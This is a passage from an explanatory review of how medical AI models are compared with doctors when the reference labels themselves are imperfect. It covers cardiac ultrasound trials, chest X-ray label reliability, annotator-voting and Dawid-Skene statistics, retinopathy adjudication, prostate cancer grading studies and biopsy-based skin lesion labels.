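After the adjustment, the algorithm's lead in sensitivity grew slightly, from 23 to 25 points, but the share of diseased eyes it missed rose from 3.2% by the original standard to 13.8%. Some of that increase may reflect the specialists' tendency to diagnose disease when in doubt, since most of the overturned cases were ambiguous.

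### Blinded judges

Hospitals often have a senior expert check a junior colleague's work, which offers another way to compare a model with people. In heart ultrasound, a sonographer traces the outline of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. The tracing is used to calculate the ejection fraction, the share of the chamber's blood pumped out with each beat. A cardiologist then reviews the tracing and corrects it if necessary. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, He, Kwan and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned each of 3,495 scans to a first tracing by an AI or by one of 25 sonographers with an average of 14 years' experience.

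The AI was trained on 144,184 ultrasound videos from Stanford, and the trial took place at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital whose videos the AI had never processed. The trial therefore compares the AI with outside experts and does not test whether it surpassed the annotators who labeled its training videos.

Ten cardiologists reviewed the full scans, each with one tracing on it, and could adjust the outline. To hide who had made the tracing, the researchers had the AI trace a single heartbeat, as the sonographers did, although it could have traced every heartbeat. When asked to guess the source, the cardiologists were right for 32% of scans, wrong for 24% and unsure about 43%. They changed the ejection fraction by more than five percentage points in 16.8% of the scans traced by the AI and 27.2% of those traced by sonographers. Their changes moved it across 35%, a threshold at which doctors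 consider implanting a defibrillator, in 1.3% and 3.1% of scans, respectively.

Random assignment and blinding make it unlikely that easier patients or attitudes towards AI explain why the cardiologists found less to correct in the AI's work. But a cardiologist who shares one of the AI's errors won't correct it, and a correction that makes a measurement worse will still count against the AI.

The cardiologists also tended to stay close to the initial value they were shown. Their final value differed from it by an average of 2.8 points when it came from the AI and 3.8 when it came from a sonographer. The final values differed more, by 6.3 and 7.2 points respectively, from earlier readings of the same scans made in ordinary care. He and colleagues attribute the smaller changes within the trial to anchoring, the tendency of an initial figure to influence later judgement.

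The earlier readings are better evidence for the AI because the cardiologists who made them had not seen its tracings. The AI still did better, but only by about one point. Those readings also came from cardiologists, so the trial can show that the AI made their results more consistent, but not that it measures the heart more accurately than they do.

### Splitting cases by expert agreement

Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for cases on which experts agree and cases on which they don't, since even good doctors score poorly on those where experts disagree. In their chest X-ray test, Gemini 3 scored almost as well as three radiologists at spotting an enlarged heart, with an F1 score of 0.66 against their 0.68. On images where all five labellers agreed, it scored 0.35 against their 0.70. Only about six of those 162 images showed an enlarged heart, so the size of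 the gap is uncertain. For lung opacity (unusually dense areas in the lungs), where more than half of the unanimous images were positive, the gap grew only from 0.05 to 0.07.

The split can also change how models rank. Gemini 3 beat the older Gemini 2.5 on the unanimous images but appeared slightly worse on the most disputed ones.

Their analysis of about 200,000 mammograms is less convincing. The dataset had no additional doctor to compare an AI with, so Elangovan and colleagues simulated one by drawing at random from the labels that also set the reference standard. The AI's accuracy was 25 points below the simulated doctor's when the two original readers had disagreed and 42 points below when they had agreed, but the simulated doctor was bound to score 100% whenever the readers agreed.

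Splitting the cases is more useful for exposing a weak model than for confirming that a model is better than the experts. When the labellers are unanimous, other experts usually score close to 100%, so a model has almost no room to do better. If the model detects a disease that all five labellers missed, the test counts this as an error.

### How far chest X-ray labels can be trusted

Many large X-ray datasets have no panel of readers whose agreement could be checked, because software extracted their labels from radiologists' routine reports. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer et al., 2026) compared labels from several datasets with the judgement of two radiologists. One radiologist checked each of 480 X-rays for a single named finding and agreed with the dataset's label on 74.4%. Agreement ranged from 63.4% for NIH ChestX-ray14,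 whose labels came from reports, to 86.3% for VinDr-CXR, whose labels came from experts reading the images. The other radiologist agreed with the labels on 66.0% of 150 different X-rays.

Label errors may not account for all of this, because the radiologists agreed on only 74.0% of the 150 X-rays that both had read. Applying the three-rater formula to the three agreement figures suggests that the labels are right about 79% of the time. This is only a rough illustration, since the figures come from partly different images and the errors may not be independent. If it is close, a perfect model would score 79% against these labels and a model that is right 90% of the time would score 73%, so a true gap of ten points would measure as less than six.

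In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (Fytas, Selby and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists in Cambridge labelled 650 X-rays without seeing the written reports, and a senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The same two radiologists also labelled the reports without seeing the images. Of the 794 findings marked as present in the image labels, 59% were marked as absent in the report labels.

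The same models scored differently against the two sets of labels. For lung opacity, their average AUC was 0.77 against the image labels and 0.73 to 0.74 against the report labels. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces, it was 0.77 and 0.71. Both sets ranked the models in nearly the same order for fluid around the lungs, with a rank correlation of 0.96. But for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the correlation was only about 0.21 among the vision-language models that had received extra training for the task, which included several of the best performers. Which of these models was best for atelectasis therefore depended largely on the labels the evaluator used.

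Neither the report labels nor the image labels are clearly correct. The radiologists who wrote the reports knew the patients' histories, which can help distinguish one condition from another, while those who labelled the images had only the picture. Radiologists agreed with each other far more when labelling reports (kappa 0.80 to 0.94 for four common findings) than when labelling images (0.15 to 0.67), but this shows only that the reports were easier to interpret consistently. Earlier studies found that models trained on report labels sometimes outscored groups of radiologists. Fytas and colleagues caution that the models' higher scores may come from matching a particular labelling convention rather than from better diagnosis.

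## How much do panels of experts help?

Researchers who don't trust one expert's labels usually ask several experts about each case. They can count the votes, give more weight to the better experts, or have the experts discuss their disagreements. How much this helps depends mainly on how many errors the experts share.

### The arithmetic of voting

When three annotators are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right on 89.6%. All three are right on 51.2% of cases (0.8³), and exactly two are right on another 38.4% (3 × 0.8² × 0.2). With five such annotators, the majority is right on 94.2%. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, traces this reasoning to the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved in 1785 that a majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows, if its members err independently and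 each is right more than half the time.

Now suppose each annotator is still right 80% of the time, but all of them are wrong on the same 10% of cases. On the other 90%, each annotator is right about 88.9% of the time, and their errors are independent.

| Annotators | Majority accuracy, independent errors | Majority accuracy, all wrong together on 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
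| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |

When annotators share errors, three are still much better than one, but going from five to nine adds less than a percentage point of accuracy, and no panel can exceed 90%.

Keeping votes secret does not make errors independent. *Jury Theorems* points out that people who never speak to each other still make the same mistakes if they have the same training or see the same misleading evidence. Retinal photographs often contain misleading evidence. Krause and colleagues found 193 images on which the majority vote of three ophthalmologists differed from the specialists' adjudicated grade. Of these differences, 39 concerned artefacts, such as marks left by dust on the lens, and in 33 of the 39 the ophthalmologists had graded the eye too severely. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*,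 argue that many expert panels violate Condorcet's assumption of independence because their members share the same evidence. Adding doctors gives a better estimate of how doctors read the photograph, which may differ from what is in the eye.

Voting lowers accuracy on cases that mislead most annotators. If each annotator is right on only 40% of these cases, a majority of three is right on 35.2% and a majority of five on 31.7%. A panel can therefore be more accurate than a single annotator overall but less accurate on the hardest cases.

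The cases on which experts disagree may be the ones that matter most. In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three specialists in Poland graded photographs from 335 screening visits. All three agreed on 110 patients, 98% of whom had no retinopathy. Of the 36 patients with worse than mild disease, they agreed on the severity for only two.

### Estimating each annotator's errors

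A majority vote counts a careful annotator and a careless one equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each annotator's error rates without knowing any true labels. The method alternates between guessing the labels and guessing the error rates:

1. Guess the true label of every case, for example by majority vote.
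2. Treat those guesses as correct, and count how often each annotator gave each label to cases of each class. This produces a table of error rates for each annotator and an estimate of how common each class is.
3. Use these estimates to recalculate how likely each class is for every case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. A case that is 70% likely to be diseased now counts as 0.7 of a diseased case and 0.3 of a healthy one.

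Step 3 uses Bayes' theorem:

probability of class *k* ∝ (share of cases in class *k*) × (probability of each annotator's answer if the class is *k*, multiplied together)

For example, suppose half of all cases are diseased. Anna flags 95% of diseased cases and 5% of healthy ones, while Ben and Carl each flag 60% of diseased cases and 30% of healthy ones. Anna flags a case that Ben and Carl both clear. If the case is diseased, the chance of these three answers is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152. If it is healthy, the chance is 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245. The probability of disease is 0.152 / (0.152 + 0.0245) = 86%, so the method labels the case diseased even though the majority cleared it.

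Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2020), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, applied the model to five dentists who looked for decay in X-rays of the same teeth. By its estimates, four of the dentists correctly identified 90% to 99% of healthy teeth but found only 41% to 71% of decayed ones. The fifth found 91% of the decayed teeth but also called 31% of the healthy ones decayed. In a majority vote, the four cautious dentists would always outvote the fifth, but the model accounts for their tendency to miss decay. However, its estimates come entirely from the dentists' answers, so "decayed" means whichever hidden class best explains their pattern of agreement. With two classes, the model is the same as Hui and Walter's latent-class model.

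Pullin and colleagues also reanalysed Dawid and Skene's original data, in which five anaesthetists rated the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. For 40 of the patients, the model gave one category a probability close to 100%. For one of the others, the single best-fitting set of error rates gave a 98% probability of belonging to the second category, but averaging over all plausible error rates gave only 62%. Using only the best-fitting rates greatly overstated the certainty because there were so few patients. The anaesthetists had worked from the same completed form for each patient, so a mistake on the form could have misled all of them.

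Dawid and Skene's method works well when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated five expert and seven mediocre annotators, with three labels per item. The method recovered 88.7% of the true labels, compared with 85.4% for majority vote. In a second simulation, where annotators' error rates differed between the two classes, the figures were 88.1% and 79.4%. Weighting each annotator by a single reliability score did no better than majority vote in that second simulation, because one score cannot represent an annotator who is good at recognising one class and bad at the other.

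Shared errors undermine the method because it treats every answer as separate evidence. Suppose Anna is right 85% of the time and Ben 75%, and Carl copies Ben. When Anna disagrees with them, she is right about 65% of the time. A calculation that treats Carl's answer as independent gives her a 39% chance of being right and therefore selects Ben's answer, even though it uses the correct error rate for each person. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) works through a similar failure with three language models as annotators, two of which share training data and prompts.

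Newer methods try to model why annotators agree. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024), in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty*, also estimate how hard each case is, so that annotators who all fail on one hard case don't all look careless. *JABER* (2026) tracks two explanations for agreement, that the label is right and that the annotators share a bias, and updates both as new judgements arrive. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that simpler models that assume independent errors are still much better than treating one imperfect test as the truth, even when that assumption is wrong.

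### A network that predicts each doctor

Guan and colleagues kept track of which doctor gave each grade during training, instead of combining the grades beforehand. The grades came from 54 ophthalmologists and final-year trainees, most of whom had seen only a small fraction of the retinal photographs. The network had one output for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images, and one more for all the other doctors together.

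The outputs shared a single image-processing network, which learned to find features such as haemorrhages. Each output then learned to predict one doctor's grades. When a doctor had not graded an image, training on that image did not update that doctor's output. For a new photograph, the network predicted the grade each of the 31 doctors would give and averaged the predictions.

Guan and colleagues then learned a weight for each doctor. For each training image, the program combined its predicted grades for the doctors who had *not* graded it, compared the result with the actual grades from those who had, and adjusted the weights to bring the two closer. This tends to give more weight to reliable doctors. It also gives more weight to a doctor whose errors differ from everyone else's, because that doctor's predicted grades improve the average more.

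They tested the networks against adjudicated grades, having removed from the training data all grades by doctors who had graded test images. The figures are averages over ten training runs:

| Training method | Error on five grades |
|---|---|
| Predict the doctors' average grade | 23.83% |
| Same, after estimating the true labels from doctors' reliability | 23.74% |
| Predict each doctor, then average equally | 21.86% |
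| Predict each doctor, then average with learned weights | 20.58% |

The full method removed 3.25 percentage points of error, or about one error in seven. Letting the weights vary from image to image did not reduce error further. A method based on Dawid and Skene's, which cleaned the labels before training, reduced error by only 0.09 points. One likely reason is that only a few doctors graded each photograph, so there were few grades to compare.

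Guan and colleagues also improved the baseline network by training it on all five grades, which contain more information than a yes-or-no label. Its AUC for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.956 to 0.971. Modelling the doctors individually with learned weights raised it only to 0.975.

The experiment compared networks only with each other. It shows that a network can make better use of the same grades, but not that the network became more accurate than the doctors who graded the training images.

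### What discussion adds

In Krause and colleagues' study, three retina specialists each identified between 74.4% and 82.1% of the images with moderate or worse retinopathy, and by majority vote they identified 88.1%. They identified the other 11.9%, or 25 of 210 images, only when they discussed their disagreements.

Discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 of 1,813 images, raising it on 97 and lowering it on 16. One would expect this if a specialist who had noticed a small lesion pointed it out to two colleagues who had missed it. In a vote without discussion, those two colleagues would outvote the specialist.

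If the specialists had missed diseased eyes independently, their majority would have caught about 87%, close to the 88.1% it did catch. The study could not detect errors that all three shared, so this match does not establish that they shared few errors. They discussed only the images on which they disagreed. If all three called a diseased eye healthy, it entered the reference standard as healthy and did not count as an error for any of them.

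### A small set of better labels

Adjudicating every training image would have been too expensive. Krause and colleagues trained their model on more than 1.6 million images with ordinary grades and adjudicated 3,737 others, equal to about 0.22% of the training set. They used the adjudicated grades to tune settings such as image resolution and network design, not to train the model directly.

The resulting model was about as good as individual experts, since it caught more disease but also raised more false alarms. Its grade differed from the specialists' consensus by two or more steps in 56 cases and was too severe in 53 of them, partly because of its low threshold.

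It was a clear improvement on an earlier Google model, however. These are the AUCs for moderate or worse disease:

| Model | Scored against the specialists' majority vote | Scored against their adjudicated grades |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier model with higher-resolution images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Full new model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

(The journal abstract of Krause and colleagues gives the starting figure as 0.934 instead of 0.942.) Higher resolution alone accounts for 0.018 of the 0.044 rise measured against the adjudicated grades. The rest came from several changes made together, including more training images, a newer network design and training on all five grades. The researchers also used the adjudicated images to decide when to stop training their version of the earlier model, so the comparison does not isolate what the adjudicated grades contributed.

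The adjudicated grades may have helped indirectly. For mild disease, the benefit of higher-resolution images was obvious only when models were scored against adjudicated grades, so a team with only majority votes might have kept the smaller images. Helping the team choose larger images would be a good use of a few thousand labels, but Krause and colleagues did not test for this benefit by tuning the same model on ordinary grades. They also left for future work how much training on adjudicated grades would help.

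*Learning from multiple readings for axial spondyloarthritis classification of the sacroiliac joints* reports that a model for reading MRI scans of the joints at the base of the spine did better with consensus labels than with single readers' scores. But the paper has a similar gap, because the researchers changed the training and test labels together. The model may have learned more from consensus labels, or it may have scored higher only because fewer of its right answers conflicted with the cleaner test labels.

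### Conformity and convention

Once experts have talked to each other, their agreement is no longer independent evidence. A panel that must settle on one grade can agree on the wrong one because the only person who was right gave way to two confident colleagues. Krause and colleagues' 97 raised grades could reflect lesions that one specialist pointed out to the others, or a habit of deferring to whoever saw the most disease, and we can't tell which from the final grades.

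One way to check a panel's answers is to compare them with those of other panels. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, had five panels of three retina specialists adjudicate the same 499 images. One panel met in person, while the other four used software in which members took turns reviewing disputed images until they agreed. Agreement between the remote panels and the in-person panel ranged from a kappa of 0.921 to 0.963. If a forceful member had often swayed the meeting, the panels would probably have agreed less. But all five panels looked at the same photographs, so they could all have missed the same lesion.

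Panels can also agree on a definition without establishing a fact about the patient. The specialists in Krause and colleagues' study looked for diabetic macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. A flat photograph doesn't show swelling, so they relied on hard exudates, yellowish deposits that often accompany it. Some specialists referred any patient with deposits within two disc diameters of the centre (the disc is where the optic nerve leaves the eye), but the study's protocol for the test images set the limit at one. The specialists resolved this by discussion and regraded the images to match the protocol.

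However, the panel had used a limit of two disc diameters for the tuning images. An eye with deposits 1.5 disc diameters from the centre would need referral in one set but not in the other, even if every specialist agreed both times. Neither rule shows whether the retina is swollen. Krause and colleagues acknowledge that a proper diagnosis generally needs stereoscopic photographs or optical coherence tomography (OCT), which images the layers of the retina in cross-section.

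Pathologists who grade prostate cancer and physicians who rate chatbots' medical answers also have to agree on conventions before their labels can match. To find out whether a panel is right about the patient, researchers need outside evidence, such as the biopsies they have used to check dermatologists' votes on skin lesions.

### Training on several biased readers

Many teams cannot afford a panel, so they divide the images among several readers, and each image gets one label. The readers may tend to make opposite errors. *Using Machine Learning Methods Incorporating Individual Reader Annotations* describes an assessment of children's chest X-rays in which readers from two sites missed many cases of pneumonia but raised few false alarms, while readers from a third site did the reverse.

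Pooling labels from several readers can dilute such habits. Suppose three readers each label a third of the images. One wrongly flags 30% of healthy patients, another misses 30% of sick ones, and the third makes no errors. Only 10% of the pooled labels are then wrong for both healthy and sick patients. If the errors are spread randomly across images, the right label is by far the most common among similar images, so a network can learn it and come closer to the readers' consensus than either biased reader does.

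*Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?* (2023) tested this in a simulation. The researchers took 1,000 chest X-rays of children, half of them with pneumonia, and treated the dataset's labels as the readers' consensus. They then made 5% to 25% of the labels wrong. The errors were random in some runs, and all false alarms or all missed cases in others. An ordinary network trained on these labels had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.79 on 624 test images with the original labels.

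The researchers also penalised a second network for giving different answers to two altered copies of the same X-ray, such as one flipped left to right. This makes it harder for the network to memorise a wrong label from details of a single image. Its AUC was between 0.75 and 0.84, and it fell much less as random errors increased. The researchers tuned the strength of the penalty on correctly labelled images, which a real project would first have to obtain.

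The paper reports that this network came closer to the consensus than the individual biased readers did in most cases. That can only be true if those readers were fairly inaccurate. For a reader who gives yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a reader who is wrong on 25% of both healthy and sick patients scores 0.75, and one who is wrong on 5% of both scores 0.95, well above any network in the experiment.

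The simulation also assigned errors to X-rays at random, whereas real readers tend to make mistakes on particular kinds of image. The researchers warn that if all readers share a bias, for example because the edge of a lesion is unclear, correcting it is "near impossible". They recommend testing on an outside dataset to reveal such a bias, which works only if the outside labels don't have it too.

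## What has prostate cancer grading shown?

Researchers have compared models and pathologists at grading prostate cancer using three standards: individual pathologists' grades, specialists' grades and patients' later outcomes. A model that looks better than pathologists by one standard may not look better by another.

Pathologists grade prostate cancer by the arrangement of the tumour's glands under a microscope. In the Gleason system, which dates from 1966, pattern 3 consists of small, separate glands, pattern 4 of fused or poorly formed ones, and pattern 5 of cells that barely form glands. Pathologists rarely report patterns 1 and 2 today. The Gleason score of a biopsy, a sample taken with a needle, is the most common pattern plus the highest of the others, such as 3 + 4 = 7. Scores fall into five grade groups: 3 + 3 is group 1, 3 + 4 is group 2, 4 + 3 is group 3, any score of 8 is group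 4, and 9 or 10 is group 5. The group helps doctors decide whether to operate, give radiotherapy or monitor the patient.

Pathologists often disagree about these grades. In *An international multi-institutional validation study of the algorithm for prostate cancer detection* (Tolkach, Ovtcharov and colleagues, 2023), ten pathologists, eight of them specialists, graded 227 slides from Cologne. At least six of the ten chose the same grade group on only 151 slides. Each pathologist's average weighted kappa with the others was between 0.62 and 0.80.

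### A model trained on outlined tissue

Nagpal, Foote and colleagues (2019), in *Development and validation of a deep learning algorithm for improving Gleason scoring*, trained a Google model to grade prostates that surgeons had removed. Pathologists spent about 900 hours outlining areas of tissue and labelling each as Gleason pattern 3, 4 or 5 or as tumour-free. This produced 112 million labelled image patches, from 1,226 slides according to the abstract but 912 according to the results section. A neural network learned to classify the patches. A second, simpler model learned from 1,159 pathologist grades of whole slides to predict the grade group from the amount of each pattern.

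The test set had 331 slides, each from a different patient. At least three general pathologists reviewed each slide, then one of three specialists read their comments and set the reference grade, so each reference grade was one specialist's judgement. Nagpal and colleagues excluded 20 other cases because the specialist could not give a confident diagnosis, which probably removed some of the hardest ones.

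The model matched the reference on 70% of slides, compared with an average of 61% for 29 general pathologists, a statistically significant difference. Ten of the pathologists graded every slide. Their accuracies ranged from 53% to 73%, and the model was more accurate than eight of them.

It is less clear whether the model surpassed its own annotators. The study involved 35 pathologists: the 29 generalists, the three specialists, and three others who labelled slides only for training and tuning. The article's main text does not report how many of the 29 also labelled training slides or how accurate the training labels were. The model outperformed general pathologists, some of whom may have been its annotators, but this does not show that it was more accurate than the labels it learned from.

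Part of the model's advantage may have come from measuring areas. A tumour belongs in group 2 if it has slightly more pattern 3 than pattern 4, and in group 3 if it has slightly more pattern 4. Pathologists estimate these proportions by eye, whereas the model adds up thousands of patches. Its average error in estimating the amounts of patterns 3 and 4 was 4–6% lower than the average pathologist's. A model can therefore grade whole slides better than its annotators even if it recognises each pattern no better than they do.

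### Labels from routine reports

Bulten, Pinckaers and colleagues (2019) measured the quality of their training labels in *Automated Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies using Deep Learning*. They collected 5,834 biopsies from 1,243 patients at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands. They took each biopsy's Gleason score from the report written during the patient's care rather than asking pathologists to grade the biopsies again. Some reports were so brief or inconsistent that it was hard to tell which score belonged to which biopsy.

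The reports did not label individual glands, which the network needed for training, so Bulten and colleagues generated these labels in stages:

1. Existing software outlined the tumour in each biopsy.
2. A first network trained only on biopsies with a single pattern, such as 3 + 3, in which every tumour gland could have the same label.
3. That network labelled the glands in all the training biopsies, including those with mixed patterns.
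4. A program used the reports to remove labels that were clearly wrong, and the final network trained on the rest.

Three specialists, each with more than 20 years' experience, set the reference grades for 535 test biopsies. They settled most by agreement or majority vote and discussed the 27 most difficult in a meeting. Bulten and colleagues also took grades for the test biopsies from the original reports, as they had for training. These grades matched the specialists' grade group 72% of the time, with a kappa of 0.853. The network's kappa was 0.918, so by this measure it was more accurate than the reports that supplied its training labels.

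Some of the label errors probably came from matching a report's score to the wrong biopsy, a random error that a network can easily overcome. The pathologists who wrote the reports might have scored higher than 0.853 if they had graded each test biopsy separately. So although the network was more accurate than the labels, it may not have been more accurate than the pathologists.

Bulten and colleagues compared the network with a panel of 13 pathologists and two trainees from ten countries, who graded 100 of the test biopsies. The panel members' kappas against the specialists' grades ranged from 0.473 to 0.947, with a median of 0.819. The network's kappa was 0.854, higher than that of ten of the 15 panel members. The network did significantly better than the members with less than 15 years' experience, and about as well as the others.

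On exact matches, however, the network beat only three of the 15 panel members, because it often confused group 2 with group 3 and group 4 with group 5. Weighted kappa barely penalises such errors, although one of them could change a patient's treatment. The network's exact accuracy did not differ significantly from the panel's median, but this measure does not support the claim that it outperformed most of the panel.

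The network and the pathologists seem to have made partly different mistakes. In Bulten, Balkenhol and colleagues (2020), *Artificial intelligence assistance significantly improves Gleason grading of prostate biopsies by pathologists*, a panel of 14 pathologists graded biopsies with and without the network's output. Their median kappa was 0.799 without it and 0.872 with it. As a group, the assisted pathologists did better than either the unassisted pathologists or the network alone, which they could not have done by simply copying the network.

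### The PANDA challenge

*Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) describes PANDA, an open competition in which 1,290 developers trained models on 10,616 biopsies. Just under half of the biopsies came from Radboud and were labeled from routine reports. The rest came from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden, where a single specialist had graded them.

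Several teams tried to clean the labels. Their programs removed or relabelled biopsies whose label was far from the model's prediction, and repeated the process as the model improved. This can correct random errors but not shared ones.

The organisers selected 15 teams' algorithms and tested them on biopsies that the developers had never seen. They also compared them with general pathologists on two smaller sets, using specialist panels as the reference:

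| Test biopsies | General pathologists' average kappa | Algorithms' average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 70 from Radboud, graded by 13 pathologists from eight countries | 0.765 | 0.876 |
| 237 from the United States, graded by 20 US pathologists | 0.820 | 0.828 |

The algorithms' lead was significant on the Dutch biopsies but not on the American ones. The Dutch biopsies came from a hospital that had supplied training data, which probably helped the algorithms. The two groups of pathologists also differed, so the change of hospital may not explain the whole drop in the algorithms' lead.

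On the American biopsies, the algorithms missed 1.9% of cancers on average and the pathologists missed 7.3%. But a typical algorithm correctly identified only 75% of the healthy biopsies, compared with 95% for a typical pathologist. Bulten and colleagues think this is probably because the teams had chosen their thresholds using European slides.

The algorithms also reached a kappa of 0.868 on 330 other Swedish biopsies. The specialist who graded these had also labelled the Swedish training data, so the algorithms could have scored well partly by imitating that person's habits.

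Tolkach and colleagues later tested the winning algorithm on slides from Germany and Austria while validating their own tool. The winning algorithm's average kappas with the pathologists were 0.72 and 0.69, compared with 0.77 and 0.72 for the team's tool. Both programs were within the range of the individual pathologists, so neither was clearly better than all of them.

### Do the better grades predict survival?

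Doctors use Gleason grades to predict how dangerous a cancer is, so the grades can be checked against patients' outcomes without relying on another pathologist's opinion. The usual measure is the c-index, which extends the AUC to patients followed for different lengths of time. It is roughly the probability that, of two patients, the one with the higher predicted risk has the bad outcome first.

Nagpal and colleagues had follow-up data for 320 of their 331 patients. They recorded whether the disease had progressed or whether a blood test suggested that it had returned. They calculated one c-index from the grade groups and another from the estimated percentages of each pattern:

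| Measure | General pathologists | Model | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the specialists' grades | 0.61 | 0.70 | Set the reference |
| C-index from grade groups | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| C-index from pattern percentages | 0.674 | 0.697 | 0.690 |

The model also predicted outcomes better than the general pathologists did, but this lead was much less convincing than its lead when specialists were the reference. Nagpal and colleagues call it a trend that needs a larger study. The specialists' grade groups predicted outcomes best, which gives some reason to trust them as a reference. Their lead over the model disappeared when the percentages replaced the grade groups, possibly because sorting cases into a few groups discards the model's finer measurements.

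Wulczyn, Nagpal and colleagues (2021) used deaths as the outcome in a larger study, *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading*. They trained a newer network on the same 112 million patches and applied it to 2,807 patients whose prostates had been removed in Graz, Austria. Half of the patients were followed for at least 13 years, and 134 died of prostate cancer. The original reports gave a grade group for 1,517 of the patients, 53 of whom died of the disease.

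Among those 1,517 patients, the AI's risk score had a c-index of 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the pathologists' reported grade groups. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.01 to 0.15, so the true advantage could be large or negligible. When the researchers divided the AI's scores into five groups of the same sizes as the pathologists' grade groups, its c-index was 0.85. The pathologists had placed 436 patients in groups 3 to 5. The AI assigned 181 of them to its two lowest-risk groups, and none of these 181 died of prostate cancer.

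The comparison favoured the AI in two ways. First, Wulczyn and colleagues calculated its risk score from the percentages of patterns 4 and 5, weighting each by fitting a statistical model to deaths in the same group of patients. They left out each patient when calculating that patient's score, which limits overfitting, but the pathologists' grades were not fitted to these patients' outcomes. Converting the AI's percentages directly into grade groups gave qualitatively similar results. Second, the pathologists' reports dated from 2000 to 2014, when the grading rules were changing, so current pathologists might do better.

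The pathologists in Graz had not labelled the training patches, so the model surpassed doctors other than its annotators. On the available evidence, models still outperform general pathologists when judged against survival instead of specialists' grades. It is not known whether they predict deaths better than specialists do. Wulczyn and colleagues did not compare the AI with specialists, but they recommend doing so as a next step.

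### Models trained on outcomes

A model can also learn directly from outcomes. *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning* (Esteva, Feng and colleagues, 2022) used 16,204 slides from 5,654 patients in five randomised radiotherapy trials, with a median follow-up of 11.4 years. An image network first learned, without labels from pathologists, to recognise whether two altered patches came from the same original. A second model combined the network's description of each patient's slides with clinical data and learned to predict events such as cancer spread or death.

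Esteva and colleagues set aside a fifth of the patients for testing and compared the model with the NCCN risk groups, which doctors widely use to choose treatments. These sort patients into low, intermediate and high risk by Gleason score, tumour stage and the level of PSA, a protein in the blood. The main results for the 931 test patients whose slides all predated treatment were:

| Outcome | AUC of NCCN risk groups | AUC of model |
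|---|---|---|
| Spread to distant organs within 5 years | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Death from prostate cancer within 10 years | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Death from any cause within 10 years | 0.57 | 0.65 |

These gains are sizeable, but they do not show that the model reads slides better than pathologists. Its inputs included the pathologists' Gleason scores, along with age, stage and PSA, and it did worse when it had only the images. It could also use exact values, whereas the NCCN system has three broad categories. A model trained on the same clinical data without the images would have been a better comparison. Esteva and colleagues also fixed the baseline for one of the main comparisons in advance, by choosing the test set so that the NCCN groups' AUC for five-year spread would be between 0.70 and 0.75, in line with earlier studies.

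Patient outcomes can also help researchers revise the grading scale. *Artificial intelligence unravels interpretable malignancy grades of prostate cancer on histology images* describes a system with four risk groups, developed using AI and data from 2,647 patients whose prostates had been removed. The system predicted recurrence and death from prostate cancer better than the five standard grade groups. A model that follows the standard scale perfectly may therefore miss information in the tissue about how the patient will fare.

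Esteva's company, Artera, sells a test of this kind called ArteraAI Prostate. In July 2025 the US medical regulator, the FDA, authorised it through a route for devices with no equivalent on the market. Artera describes it as the first AI software authorised to predict long-term outcomes in prostate cancer that has not spread. The FDA puts Artera's breast cancer test in the same regulatory category, according to the agency's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for that test. In June 2026 Artera announced a version of ArteraAI Prostate for cancer that has spread but still responds to hormone treatment.

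Better predictions help patients only if they lead to better treatment decisions. Artera has set up a national registry to study how useful the prostate test is in practice. The first patient joined in August 2026, according to Imaging Technology News' *First Patient Entrolled in DIRECT-AI Registry for Prostate Cancer Study* (2026).

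## What changes when a better test supplies the labels?

A panel cannot correct an error that all its members share. Sometimes, though, the hospital also has the result of a better test for the same patient, such as a biopsy of the mole, a three-dimensional scan of the eye or a genetic test of the tumour. Researchers can use that result as the label and still give the model only the ordinary image. The model then learns to predict the result from an image that doctors usually judge by eye.

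### The same skin images with two sets of labels

Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, compared the two kinds of label directly, using 804 magnified photographs of biopsied skin lesions, half melanomas and half nevi (harmless moles). Dermatologists at nine German university hospitals classified the photographs, with about 21 judging each one. Each photograph therefore had two labels, the dermatologists' majority vote and the biopsy result.

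The researchers trained the same network, a standard image classifier called ResNet-50, on each set of labels. They scored both versions against both sets on 384 of the images, always keeping the tested images out of training. These are the average accuracies over ten runs:

| Labels used for training | Scored against the vote | Scored against the biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 75.03% | 64.24% |
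| Biopsy | 64.53% | 73.80% |

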